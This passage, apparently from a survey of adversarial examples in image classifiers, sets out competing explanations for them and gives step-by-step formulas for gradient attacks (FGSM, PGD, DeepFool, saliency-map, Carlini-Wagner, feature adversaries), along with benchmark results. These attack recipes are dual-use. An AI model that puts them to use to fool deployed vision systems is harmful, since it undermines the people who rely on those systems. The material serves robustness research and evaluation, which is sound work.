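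This objection doesn't affect the factor of √n between aligned and random changes. High dimension explains why an adversarial perturbation has a much larger effect than noise of the same size, but not why the perturbation can be so small compared with the image. A perturbation can be that small only if wᵀx stays small while the total size of the weights is large. This requires the weights to respond to patterns that are nearly absent from real images, and enlarging a digit adds no such patterns.

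Tanay and Griffin also built a problem on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The images are 100 by 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half and a right half that is all black in one class and all white in the other. A support vector machine trained on 5,000 images of each class gave the left half weights near zero and the right half equal weights. The smallest change that brings an image to the classifier's boundary turns the right half grey, and a person would also place the resulting image between the classes. This is a counterexample to the claim by Goodfellow and colleagues that linear behaviour in high-dimensional spaces is "sufficient to cause adversarial examples", since the classifier is linear and the images have 10,000 pixels. Linear models can still have adversarial examples, but their argument doesn't predict which data will produce them.

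A third objection is that the perturbations that fool linear classifiers on MNIST are easy to see and resemble the average image of a 3 minus the average image of a 7, whereas those that fool GoogLeNet look like noise and are invisible when added to an image. Goodfellow and colleagues had cited the failure of linear classifiers as support for their account, but Tanay and Griffin thought this failure might be a different, milder problem.

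### The tilted boundary

Their own explanation starts from the fact that real images vary a lot in some directions of pixel space and hardly at all in others. In two dimensions, the images could be points spread along a horizontal line, with a vertical boundary between the two classes. Tilting the boundary around the point where it crosses the line, until it is almost horizontal, leaves the classes separated at the same place but brings the boundary close to every image. The shortest path from an image to the boundary then leaves the line, in a direction in which real images don't vary.

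Tanay and Griffin calculated the effect of tilting the decision boundary for normally distributed data with a variance of 1 along one direction and one millionth along the other. Increasing the tilt from 9 to 81 degrees changes the label of only 0.2% of the images, so accuracy on a test set would barely change, but the typical distance to the boundary shrinks to about a sixth of what it was.

They then showed that training can cause such a tilt. They trained classifiers on the 3s and 7s with different strengths of regularisation, the penalty that keeps a classifier from fitting its training data too closely. They measured the tilt as the angle from the boundary halfway between the average 3 and the average 7. It was about 4 degrees with the strongest regularisation and 83 degrees at or near the weakest setting, where the classifier overfitted. The perturbations needed to fool the overfitted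 classifiers were smaller and looked like noise, as they do for deep networks. Tanay and Griffin therefore suggested that adversarial examples in deep networks are also a symptom of overfitting.

They offered no remedy for deep networks. Ordinary weight penalties helped only when the classifier worked directly on pixel values. After whitening, a common step that rescales all directions to equal variance, a support vector machine had a test error of 1.5%, but changes of the order of 10⁻¹⁸ could fool it. Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019) conjectured in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* that adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples regenerated as the network changes, works by removing the tilt.

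### Patterns that predict the label but are easy to change

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) showed that adversarial perturbations contain a great deal of information that helps to classify new images. If overfitting caused adversarial examples, the perturbations should contain none.

They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. For two classes with labels y of 1 and −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, so that for some positive ρ

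E[y f(x)] ≥ ρ

where E is the average over the data. It is robustly useful if some correlation survives the worst allowed perturbation δ of each image, so that for some positive γ

E[min y f(x + δ)] ≥ γ

A useful, non-robust feature correlates with the label, but an attacker can cancel or reverse that correlation. Ordinary training rewards any feature that predicts the label, so it does not favour a cat's ears over a faint pattern that predicts "cat" equally well.

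To test whether such patterns exist, they perturbed each CIFAR-10 training image, within an L2 distance of 0.5, so that an ordinary network would assign it a chosen wrong class, and then labelled the image with that class. A person looking at the new training set would see dogs labelled "cat" and think the labels were mistaken. When the wrong classes were chosen at random, a new network trained only on these images still classified 63.3% of the original test images correctly, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

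In another version, each class always received the same wrong label, so a network that relied on the visible content of the images would consistently give the wrong answer. The new network still reached 43.7% accuracy, which it could have learned only from the perturbations. In a response to the paper, Gabriel Goh found that a little of the accuracy in the random version may have come from robust features that leaked into the perturbations.

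Ilyas and colleagues also tried removing the non-robust features. They computed new training images that kept only the features an adversarially trained network responds to, then trained another network on them in the ordinary way. It correctly classified 85.4% of unaltered test images, and 48.2% under attack at an L2 epsilon of 0.25. Ordinary training on the original images gave 95.25% and 4.49%. Changing only the training data made the network substantially more robust, though the adversarially trained network did far better, with 82.48% under the same attack.

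These experiments count heavily against overfitting as the main cause, because a pattern that helps on new test images is not an accident of the training set. They are easier to reconcile with the linear explanation. The network relies on a faint pattern spread over many pixels because the pattern predicts the label well in the data, and linearity explains why many small aligned changes can reverse it. Ilyas and colleagues objected to linearity as a full explanation, arguing that some adversarial examples violate it and that less linear classifiers have not proved more robust.

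They also accepted that non-robust features are not the only cause. Preetum Nakkiran had constructed adversarial examples from which a new network could learn nothing useful about the original classes.

### More features than dimensions

Since 2022, some researchers have looked for the cause in how networks store features. Here a feature is a direction in a layer's space of activations. A layer with d units has room for only d directions at right angles, but it can hold more features than that if their directions overlap slightly. This is called superposition. It works well as long as few features are active at once. If vᵢ is the direction of feature i, with length 1, and aᵢ is how strongly the feature is active, then reading off feature j gives

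aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼᵀvᵢ), summed over all i other than j

The sum is interference, which is usually small. But an attacker can slightly activate many overlapping features, each in the direction that makes their effects on feature j add up. Goodfellow and colleagues made the same argument about pixels.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, proposed that superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. They trained small networks to represent 100 features in 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. Making the features rarer allowed a network to store more of them. The number of features per dimension correlated with vulnerability at about 0.99, and adversarial training reduced that number. However, vulnerability dipped when the features formed pairs pointing in opposite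 directions, so their arrangement matters as well as their number.

Their evidence from a real image classifier, ResNet18, is less direct because nobody can count its features. They trained sparse autoencoders to reconstruct its activations and found that the autoencoders made smaller errors on more robust versions of the network. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that other differences between the networks could explain the smaller errors. It also reports that Bereska and colleagues, using a different method, found that adversarial training can increase the number of features.

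Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, ran a cleaner test with a small linear network. The network had to identify which of k classes had the most evidence in its input, after passing that input through m dimensions. When m was smaller than k, the attacks closely matched the direction predicted from the overlaps between classes, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. This is expected in a linear network, because the predicted direction is the gradient of the difference between two logits. The more informative result came when m equalled k and each class had its own direction at right angles to the others. In 1,000 attempts, no attack changed the network's answer without also changing the correct answer.

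The results for image classifiers were less clear. Stevinson and colleagues put a narrow layer before the logits of vision transformers, networks that process an image as a series of patches. On CIFAR-10, the overlaps between class directions predicted how a perturbation moved the logits of uninvolved classes, with a correlation of 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten, one for each class. But *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that robustness stayed low at every width, so removing the pressure to share directions in this layer did not remove the adversarial examples. Stevinson and colleagues conclude only that superposition is sufficient to cause vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

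### What the evidence favours

In March 2026, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli gave a different geometric account in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They started from random noise and followed the gradient to sample images to which a network gave a class more than 90% probability. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, these images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, while real photographs of a class varied in about 10. They argue that a region with this many dimensions passes close to every image. Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had regions with fewer dimensions, down to about 250.

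The high dimension could be a result of the network's vulnerability rather than its cause. If a tiny step from noise is enough to reach 90% confidence, the sampled images are still almost pure noise, which varies in every dimension.

Non-robust features are the best-supported explanation of adversarial examples in trained image classifiers. Ilyas and colleagues changed the training data of full-sized networks and got the results their explanation predicts, whereas the best evidence for superposition comes from toy networks. Yet features of the data can't fully explain adversarial examples, because untrained networks also have them. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) studies convolutional networks with random weights and cites an earlier result that a single gradient step finds adversarial examples in random two-layer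 networks.

That fits the linear explanation, which is still the best account of why an attack that takes so little computation works and why random noise of the same size has so little effect. But explaining why trained networks respond to those particular directions also requires considering the data. Gorton and Lewis wrote in 2025 that there was no consensus on the basic mechanism. Stevinson and colleagues expect several causes to contribute, with each attack exploiting whichever weakness requires the smallest change.

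## Iterative attacks and what each one minimises

The fast gradient sign method computes one gradient and takes one step, so it relies on the loss being nearly linear over the whole distance ε. The attacks that followed in 2015 and 2016 take many steps and recompute the gradient after each one. They differ from one another in which measure of distortion they keep small, and the closest adversarial example under one measure is usually not the closest under another.

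### One boundary, three nearest points

A linear classifier with two input features could assign labels by the sign of the score f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ + b. Its weight vector w = (3, 4) has length 5. If an input has a score of 5, a change r reaches the boundary when 3r₁ + 4r₂ = −5. Many changes satisfy this equation, and which one is smallest depends on how size is measured.

| Measure | Smallest change | Size |
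|---|---|---|
| L2 | (−0.6, −0.8) | a length of 1 |
| L-infinity | (−5/7, −5/7) | 5/7, or about 0.71, on each input |
| L0 | (0, −1.25) | one input changed |

With weights w of 3 and 4 and a score of 5, the shortest path to the boundary in L2 runs at right angles to it, along w. Its length is the score divided by the length of w, which is 5/5 = 1. L-infinity measures only the largest change, so moving both inputs by the same amount gives the same L-infinity size as moving one. Each unit of movement then lowers the score by 3 + 4 = 7, so both inputs need to move by 5/7. L0 counts the inputs changed, and changing one is enough. The input with the larger weight needs to move by 5/4, and the other by 5/3. If the inputs were pixels between 0 and 1, both of these changes would be too large, and the smallest L0 would be 2.

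Each solution is larger than necessary by the other measures. The L0 solution is 25% longer in L2 than it needs to be, and the L2 solution changes the second input by 0.8 when 0.71 would be enough. Comparing two attacks is therefore only fair under a measure that both are designed to keep small. In a deep network, the gradient takes the place of w. An attack designed for L2 follows the gradient itself, and one designed for L-infinity uses only its signs.

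### Repeating the gradient sign step

In July 2016, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, extended the fast gradient sign method by repeating it with small steps. Starting from x₀ = x, the update is

xₙ₊₁ = clip(xₙ + α sign(∇J(xₙ, y)))

where J is the loss on the correct label y. The clip operation brings every value back to within ε of its original value and inside the range from 0 to 255. Kurakin and colleagues set α to 1, so that each pixel moves by one grey level at a time. They took either ε + 4 or 1.25ε steps, whichever was fewer, which gives 10 steps for ε = 8 and 20 for ε = 16. A pixel that always moves the same way reaches its limit after ε steps, and the extra steps leave some room for pixels that change direction.

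Kurakin and colleagues called this the basic iterative method, also known as the iterated gradient sign method. Any wrong label counts as a success, which on ImageNet can produce uninteresting mistakes, such as one breed of sled dog for another. They therefore added a targeted version that aims for the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability on the original image. It subtracts the sign of the loss gradient for that class instead of adding the sign of the loss gradient for the correct class.

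Kurakin and colleagues compared the methods on Inception v3, a convolutional network from Google, using all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The one-step method halved the network's accuracy even at ε = 2, the smallest value tested. Accuracy then barely changed until ε reached 32, and it approached zero only at 128, by which point people could not recognise the images either. The basic iterative method lowered accuracy more than the single step for ε below 48, and the least-likely-class version made the network misclassify most images at fairly small values of ε. They attributed the difference to the size of the changes, since a single step moves nearly every pixel by the full ε whether or not that helps, while the iterative methods make finer changes that leave the picture intact.

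### Projected gradient descent

The basic iterative method is a special case of projected gradient descent, a standard optimisation method. Aleksander Madry and colleagues pointed this out, according to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), and they later made the method the basis of a way to train networks. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) gives the update for any Lp norm. If δ is the current perturbation, the next one is

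Π(δ + ηu)

where η is the step size, u is the direction of size 1 that raises the loss fastest under the chosen norm, and Π, the projection, moves the result to the nearest perturbation of size ε or less. For L-infinity, u is the sign of the gradient and Π clips each value to between −ε and ε, exactly as in the basic iterative method. For L2, u is the gradient divided by its own length, and Π shrinks any perturbation that has become too long back to length ε.

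Projected gradient descent adds a random start. *Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) describes the L-infinity version, which adds an independent random number between −ε and ε to each pixel before the first step. The loss has many peaks within the allowed distance, and the starting point determines which one the attack climbs. An attacker can therefore run the attack from several random starts and keep the best result. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) states that most attacks benefit from such restarts, especially against networks trained to be robust, because restarts explore more of the space.

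Like the fast gradient sign method, projected gradient descent doesn't search for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification, so estimating that perturbation's size requires running the attack with different values of ε.

### DeepFool: stepping to the nearest linearised boundary

For a linear classifier with two classes, the nearest point on the boundary has an exact formula. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, applied it to deep networks by treating the network as linear, jumping to where the boundary would then be, and repeating the calculation from the new point. With two classes, each step is

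r = −f(x) ∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖₂²

With w = (3, 4) and a score of 5, this gives −5/25 × (3, 4), or (−0.6, −0.8). A linear classifier needs only this one step. In a nonlinear network, the first step usually lands slightly short of the boundary or beyond it, and the algorithm repeats the process until the label changes. Because the steps can converge to a point exactly on the boundary, the algorithm finally multiplies the total perturbation by 1.02 to push the image across.

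With more classes, there is a boundary between the current class and each of the others. DeepFool estimates the distance to each one as

|fₖ(x) − f꜀(x)| / ‖∇fₖ(x) − ∇f꜀(x)‖₂

where c is the original class and k is a rival, and then steps towards the nearest. The class with the second-highest score is not always the nearest. A rival that is 2 behind, with a gradient difference of length 1, is at a distance of 2, while one that is 3 behind, with a gradient difference of length 3, is at a distance of only 1. Every class in the comparison needs its own gradient, and the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) lists a setting that limits how many classes DeepFool considers. Since the method picks the class itself, it cannot aim at a chosen one.

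Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the L2 length of each perturbation relative to the length of the image vector.

| Network | Data | DeepFool | Fast gradient sign | L-BFGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| Network in Network | CIFAR-10 | 0.023 | 0.12 | 0.024 |
| Caffenet | ImageNet | 0.0027 | 0.035 | not run |
| GoogLeNet | ImageNet | 0.0019 | 0.047 | not run |

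DeepFool usually needed fewer than three steps. For the Network in Network classifier, it took 1.1 seconds per image, while L-BFGS took more than 50 seconds and found slightly larger perturbations.

The comparison with the fast gradient sign method is less fair. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used a single ε for each network, the smallest that fooled it on 90% of the images, so most images were changed more than necessary. They also measured the results in L2, although the fast gradient sign method is designed for L-infinity. DeepFool has an L-infinity version, which replaces the gradient with its signs and divides by the sum of its absolute values. On four small networks, DeepFool's perturbations were smaller by a factor of between three and a half and just over five in L2, but only about two to three in L-infinity.

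An attack that overestimates the smallest distortion needed to fool a network also overestimates the network's robustness. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained the Network in Network classifier further on fast gradient sign examples and measured its robustness with both DeepFool and the fast gradient sign method. The fast gradient sign method exaggerated the effect of the training and missed a loss of robustness in the first round that DeepFool detected.

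The DeepFool paper acknowledges that the method is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation. At each step, DeepFool moves toward the decision boundary that appears nearest, and it stops at the first crossing without searching along the boundary for a point closer to the original image.

### The saliency map attack: changing as few pixels as possible

L0 counts changed pixels, so it changes in whole steps and has no useful gradient. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, therefore chose pixels two at a time. Their method is called the Jacobian-based saliency map attack because it starts from the Jacobian of the class scores with respect to the pixels.

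To raise the score of a target class t, a good pixel is one that increases t's score and decreases the total of all the others. Few single pixels do both, so the attack scores pairs. For pixels p and q, let α be the sum of their two derivatives for the target class and β the sum of their derivatives for all the other classes. The attack picks the pair with the largest value of

−αβ, provided that α > 0 and β < 0

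Papernot and colleagues give an example in which one pixel has a derivative of 5 for the target class and 0.1 for the other classes combined. For a second pixel, the corresponding derivatives are −0.5 and −6. Neither pixel qualifies alone, because increasing the first slightly raises the other classes' combined output and increasing the second lowers the target's. Summing the two pixels' derivatives gives α = 4.5 for the target and β = −5.9 for the other classes, so the pair qualifies, with a score of 26.55.

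The attack sets both pixels to full brightness, removes them from the search, recomputes the Jacobian and chooses the next pair. It stops when the network returns the target label or the number of changed pixels reaches the limit. It never undoes a choice, so it can change more pixels than necessary.

Papernot and colleagues took the derivatives of the logits, before the softmax, because the softmax makes the derivatives extremely large or small. The attack needs two conditions because a pixel can raise all the logits at once. With probabilities, which add up to 1, one condition would be enough, since any rise in the target's probability means an equal fall in the total of the others and β would always equal −α.

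"The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings" reports 270,000 targeted attacks on a LeNet classifier for MNIST, covering 30,000 digits and all nine wrong labels for each. Each attack could change at most 14.5% of the pixels and took less than a second. 97.1% succeeded, and the successful ones changed an average of 4.02% of the pixels, or about 32 of 784. A version that darkened pixels instead of brightening them succeeded in only 64.7% of 9,000 attempts.

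The altered digits have bright specks on them. Papernot and colleagues asked participants whether each image showed a digit and, if so, which one. When up to 14.29% of the pixels had changed, participants named the right digit about 90% of the time, compared with 95.3% for unaltered images. This shows that the digits remained readable, but it does not establish the paper's claim that people cannot perceive the perturbation.

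The number of pixel pairs to compare grows with the square of the number of pixels. An MNIST digit has about 307,000 pairs, which is manageable. For a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels, Carlini and Wagner estimated that the search takes 2³⁶ (about 69 billion) operations per step, and they treated the attack as a failure on ImageNet. They also criticised how the attack weighs logits. It rejects a pair that raises the target class's logit by 10 and the least likely class's by 15, even though the least likely class may be too far behind for the increase to affect the label.

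### The Carlini and Wagner attacks

Carlini and Wagner designed three attacks in August 2016, one each for L2, L0 and L-infinity, and used them to defeat defensive distillation, a defence that had stopped the earlier methods. The L2 attack is the basis for the other two. Like the L-BFGS attack, it adds a penalty to the distortion and minimises the sum:

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

The penalty f replaces the cross-entropy that Szegedy and colleagues had used. With Z for the logits and t for the target class, it is

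f(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

When κ is 0, f is the highest of the other logits minus the target's logit, or 0 if the target's logit is higher. With logits of 2, 1 and 0 and the third class as the target, f is 2. Once f reaches 0, only the distortion term is left, so the optimiser shrinks the perturbation and keeps the image near the decision boundary. With a positive κ, the attack continues until the target's logit exceeds the highest of the others by κ, which produces a more confident mistake but requires more distortion.

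### Keeping pixels in range and choosing c

The pixels must stay between 0 and 1, and Carlini and Wagner ensured this by rewriting the perturbation in terms of a new variable w:

δᵢ = ½(tanh(wᵢ) + 1) − xᵢ

The tanh function returns values between −1 and 1, so xᵢ + δᵢ is a valid pixel value for any w, and the optimiser can change w freely. "Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks" used Adam, a version of gradient descent that adapts its step sizes, because it reached equally good solutions faster than the alternatives.

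They considered two simpler ways of keeping the pixels in range. The first clips the image after every step. They call this projected gradient descent, although it projects onto the range of valid pixel values, not onto the set of perturbations within ε. This clipping can disrupt optimisers that carry information from one step to the next. The second clips inside the penalty function, but if a pixel goes far out of range, the penalty's derivative with respect to that pixel is zero and the pixel may never come back. In their tests on MNIST with random targets, the average L2 distortion was 3.47 with the tanh change of variables, 3.41 with clipping after every step and 4.11 with clipping inside the function, so the change of variables, though convenient, did not produce smaller perturbations than clipping after every step.

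The constant c multiplies the penalty, as in Tabacof and Valle's version of the L-BFGS attack. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, and with c above 1 it always succeeded but produced larger perturbations. Carlini and Wagner therefore used a binary search to find the smallest c that works. In 70% of cases, the resulting distortion was within 5% of the best for any c, and in 98% it was within 30%. When testing different penalties, they tried 20 values of c for each image and ran up to 10,000 steps for each value.

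Their perturbations are so small that rounding pixels to whole grey levels can undo them, a problem most earlier work could ignore. When rounding spoiled an attack, they changed one pixel at a time until it worked again.

### Seven penalties compared

Carlini and Wagner chose the logit difference after testing seven penalties. Four of them, including cross-entropy and the logit difference, succeeded on every MNIST image. The other three used the network's probabilities without a logarithm, and with random targets and the tanh variable they succeeded only 44%, 44% and 55% of the time. Cross-entropy gave an average L2 distortion of 4.35, against 3.47 for the logit difference. Carlini and Wagner call it the worst of the seven, but their own results show that it was only the worst of the four that always succeeded. (All these distortions are about twice as large as those of the finished attack,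 so they are useful only for comparing the penalties with each other.)

They explain that no single value of c suits a penalty whose slope changes greatly between the original image and the adversarial example. They found that the target's logit rises almost linearly on a straight line between the two, so its probability follows an S-shaped curve, nearly flat at the start and steep near the boundary. They measured an average slope of 2⁻²⁰ at the original image and 2⁻¹ at the adversarial example. c has to be enormous for the attack to start moving, which makes it about a million times too large near the boundary, where the attack then moves quickly towards the target label without limiting the distortion.

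This argument works for penalties based on the probability itself, but not for cross-entropy, to which Carlini and Wagner also apply it. At the original image, the derivative of cross-entropy with respect to the target's logit is close to −1, not zero. Cross-entropy may instead produce larger distortions because it keeps falling as the target's probability approaches 1, so minimising it still increases confidence after the label has changed, whereas the logit difference stops at zero.

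### Adapting the attack to L0 and L-infinity

The L0 attack starts by letting every pixel change, then removes pixels from that set one at a time. It runs the L2 attack and estimates how much each pixel's change helped lower f by multiplying the change by the gradient of f at that pixel. It then fixes the pixel with the lowest estimate at its original value and repeats the process with the remaining pixels until the L2 attack fails. The last successful set is the answer. Removing the pixel with the smallest change instead gave 1.5 times as much L0 distortion. The saliency map attack, by contrast, starts with no pixels and adds them.

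L-infinity needs a different adjustment because it depends only on the largest change. If one pixel has changed by 0.5 and another by slightly less, gradient descent shrinks the first change while the second can grow, and the next step does the reverse. Carlini and Wagner replaced the L-infinity term with a penalty on every change above a threshold τ. They started τ at 1 and lowered it by 10% whenever all the changes were below it, until the attack could no longer succeed.

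### How the attacks compared in 2016

Carlini and Wagner then compared their attacks with the earlier ones on the same networks. The table gives the average distortion for a randomly chosen target class, with the success rate in brackets where it was below 100%.

| Measure | Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Carlini and Wagner | 16 | 13 | 410 |
| L0 | Saliency map | 56 | 58 | too slow to run |
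| L2 | Carlini and Wagner | 1.76 | 0.33 | 0.96 |
| L-infinity | Carlini and Wagner | 0.16 | 0.013 | 0.006 |
| L-infinity | Iterated gradient sign | 0.19 | 0.014 | 0.01 (99%) |
| L-infinity | Fast gradient sign | 0.26 (42%) | 0.029 (51%) | 0.064 (2%) |

The fast gradient sign method reached a random target label on only 42% of the MNIST digits, even though Carlini and Wagner tried different step sizes ε for each image.

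DeepFool can't target a chosen class, so "Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks" compares it with the best case for Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack, the easiest of the nine wrong classes. The average L2 distortion on MNIST was 1.36 for their attack and 2.11 for DeepFool, and on CIFAR-10 it was 0.17 and 0.85 respectively. Their attack had the advantage of nine separate targeted searches per image, each of which kept reducing the distortion after the label had changed. It was typically 10 to 100 times slower than the earlier L2 and L-infinity attacks, though no attack took more than a few minutes per image.

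The improvement was large in L0 and L2 but small in L-infinity, where the iterated gradient sign method was already close. For the easiest targets on CIFAR-10, that method did better than Carlini and Wagner's attack, with an average change of 0.0078 against about 0.009. Carlini and Wagner wrote that their L-infinity attack could give an ImageNet photograph any label by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel. Their average change is consistent with this when any wrong label will do (0.004, or one step out of 255), but for a random target it was 0.006, or about one and a half steps.

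The stronger attacks also changed how adversarial images looked. Papernot and colleagues had altered a black image to make the network label it as each digit in turn, and people could recognise the 0, 2, 3 and 5 in the results. Carlini and Wagner repeated the experiment with their smaller perturbations and got no recognisable digits. The earlier shapes were visible because Papernot's attack changed more pixels than it needed to.

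### Rankings in AttackBench

Researchers have since proposed many more attacks, usually testing each one on different networks and with different amounts of computation. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2025) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks under the same conditions. They ran untargeted attacks on five CIFAR-10 networks and four ImageNet networks, most of them with some defence, and allowed each attack 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. For attacks that need a fixed ε, such as projected gradient descent, they doubled or halved ε until they had one value that worked and one that failed, then searched between the two.

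To score an attack, Cinà and colleagues plotted the network's remaining accuracy against ε and measured the area A under the curve. A stronger attack brings the accuracy down sooner and has a smaller area. They also built a combined attack by taking the smallest perturbation that any of the implementations had found for each image, with area A*. If A₀ is the area when nothing succeeds, the attack's score is

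(A₀ − A) / (A₀ − A*)

A score of 100% means the attack matched the combined attack on every image. No single attack scored 100% on all the networks, so running several attacks estimates robustness better than running any one alone.

The iterated gradient sign method has held up well. In L-infinity on CIFAR-10, its best implementation came third with 94.6%, just ahead of projected gradient descent with 93.2%. Two versions of APGD, a form of projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size, came first and second with 97.6% and 97.5%. The one-step method scored 62.9%. In L2, APGD tied for first at 92.9% with DDN, which controls the perturbation's direction and length separately. In L0, a newer attack, σ-zero, scored 98.4%. Nearly all the leading attacks rescale the gradient so that its size doesn't affect the length of the step, and none of the winners uses a fixed step size.

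DeepFool was among the five worst attacks in both L2 and L-infinity, scoring 40.6% and 46.8% in the Foolbox library. Carlini and Wagner's L-infinity attack was also in the bottom five, with 62.5%. The limit on computation puts their attacks at a disadvantage, because they normally use thousands of steps for each of several values of c. The saliency map attack is in the list of attacks but not in the L0 results.

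Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack finished outside the top five overall, but its score depended heavily on whose code Cinà and colleagues ran. The extended version of *AttackBench* (2024) gives separate results for each software library. On the undefended CIFAR-10 network, where the best attack of any kind scored 98.9%, the L2 attack scored as follows:

| Library | Score |
|---|---|
| AdvLib | 96.0% |
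| Foolbox | 95.8% |
| CleverHans | 95.5% |
| ART | 84.8% |
| TorchAttacks | 65.3% |

The attack's weakest implementation scored slightly below the original DeepFool code (67.2%), while DeepFool's ART implementation scored only 47.9%. The scores are less reliable for implementations that often fail. TorchAttacks' version of APGD scored 66.2% on this network although it succeeded on only 5.2% of the images. With so few successes, the formula should give a score near zero.

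Small differences in an attack's code can greatly change its results. Some versions of Carlini and Wagner's attack compute the gradients of the two logits separately, which takes two backward passes per step instead of one, so they reach the limit on passes sooner. In L1, which adds up the absolute changes to all the pixels, APGD fell from 90.9% in the original code to 26% in ART, because ART defaulted to five random starts instead of one and the attack ran out of passes before trying smaller values of ε. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, warn that a poor implementation can make a network appear more robust than it is.

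The choice of loss function also matters. On ImageNet, the original APGD code, which used cross-entropy, scored 36.2% in L2 and 39.1% in L-infinity, while AdvLib's version, which used a loss based on differences between logits, scored 95.9% and 97%.

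## Making one image's internal representation match another's

All the attacks described so far change an image until the network's output is wrong. In November 2015, Sabour and colleagues targeted a hidden layer instead. They computed a small perturbation that gave one photograph, the source image, almost the same activations at a chosen layer as an unrelated photograph, the guide image. They called the result a feature adversary, and used the term label adversary for an adversarial example optimised to change the predicted class.

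### The objective

Let s be the source image, g the guide image and φₖ(x) the representation of an image x at layer k. A feature adversary is the x that solves

minimise ‖φₖ(x) − φₖ(g)‖₂² subject to ‖x − s‖∞ < ε

Sabour and colleagues write the limit as δ. In most experiments they set it to 10 steps out of 255, because that value worked for most images and networks and left almost no visible distortion. They raised it only for layers close to the input.

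A single forward pass of the guide gives the target activations, φₖ(g). The optimiser then runs the current image forward only as far as layer k. The derivative of the squared distance with respect to that layer's activations is 2(φₖ(x) − φₖ(g)), from which backpropagation computes the gradient with respect to the pixels. Sabour and colleagues used box-constrained L-BFGS, as Szegedy and colleagues had, but with a much smaller box that keeps every pixel within ε of its value in the source image. Because this limit is fixed, they did not have to search for a constant c.

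The objective does not include a label. Changing a label only requires one logit to exceed the others, and many different activations meet that condition, so Sabour and colleagues thought it unsurprising that labels are easy to change. Matching the guide image at FC7, the last layer before the logits in Caffenet, requires bringing 4,096 activations close to specific values at once.

A feature adversary changes only the pixels of the source image, so its existence shows that an almost unaltered photograph can produce a representation very close to the guide's. Changing the activations directly, as some training methods do, would be far easier but would prove much less, because anyone who can overwrite a layer can give it the guide's exact activations, whether or not any image near the source produces them.

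A similar result already existed for SIFT, a hand-designed method of describing small patches of an image. According to *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015), Tatu and colleagues had shown that adding adversarial noise can make the SIFT descriptions of any two images nearly identical.

### How close the match was

Sabour and colleagues measured success by dividing the distance between the perturbed image's representation and the guide's by the distance between the source's representation and the guide's. A ratio of 1 means no progress and 0 means an exact match. Below 0.5, the perturbed image's representation must be closer to the guide's than to the source's.

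At FC7 in Caffenet, the average ratio was 0.32 with ε = 5 and 0.12 with ε = 10. With ε = 5, the ratio stayed at 0.8 or above in only 0.1% of more than 20,000 pairs of source and guide. The pairs used only 20 source images but many more guides, so they give less evidence about how much the source matters.

Layers nearer the input were harder to match. At the second convolutional layer, the average ratio was 0.66 with ε = 10 and reached 0.50 only at ε = 20. The number of activations does not fully explain this, because the attack got closer to the guide at the third convolutional layer, which has 64,896 activations, than at the normalisation layer before it, which has 43,264.

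A ratio of 0.12 is also small by the standard of distances between real photographs. The perturbed image was often the guide's nearest neighbour at FC7, and much closer to it than images of the guide's class usually are to their own nearest neighbours. Only 8% of the perturbed images were closer to their source than two images of the source's class are to each other on average.

Sabour and colleagues also compared the perturbed image's three nearest neighbours, excluding the guide, with the guide's own three. On Caffenet, all three were the same for 71 of 100 pairs, and at least two were the same for 95. On GoogLeNet, all three were the same for 87 pairs, and at least two were the same for all 100.

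The labels changed too, although the attack did not optimise for them. For 100 random pairs optimised at FC7 with ε = 10, Caffenet never gave the source's label and gave the guide's in 95% of cases. On other networks, including AlexNet, GoogLeNet and versions of AlexNet trained to recognise scenes, the guide's label appeared in 97% to 100% of cases. When Sabour and colleagues tested the images on networks other than the ones they were made for, those networks misclassified an average of 54% of them, but usually not as the guide's class.

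### Rebuilding images from each layer

To see what the representations contained, Sabour and colleagues used a method by Aravindh Mahendran and Andrea Vedaldi that reconstructs an image from a layer's activations. For a feature adversary optimised at FC7, images reconstructed from the lower layers resembled the source, and those from the higher layers resembled the guide. In almost all cases, the resemblance to the guide began at the layer the attack targeted. When the attack targeted the third convolutional layer, the image reconstructed from that layer was a mixture of the two photographs.

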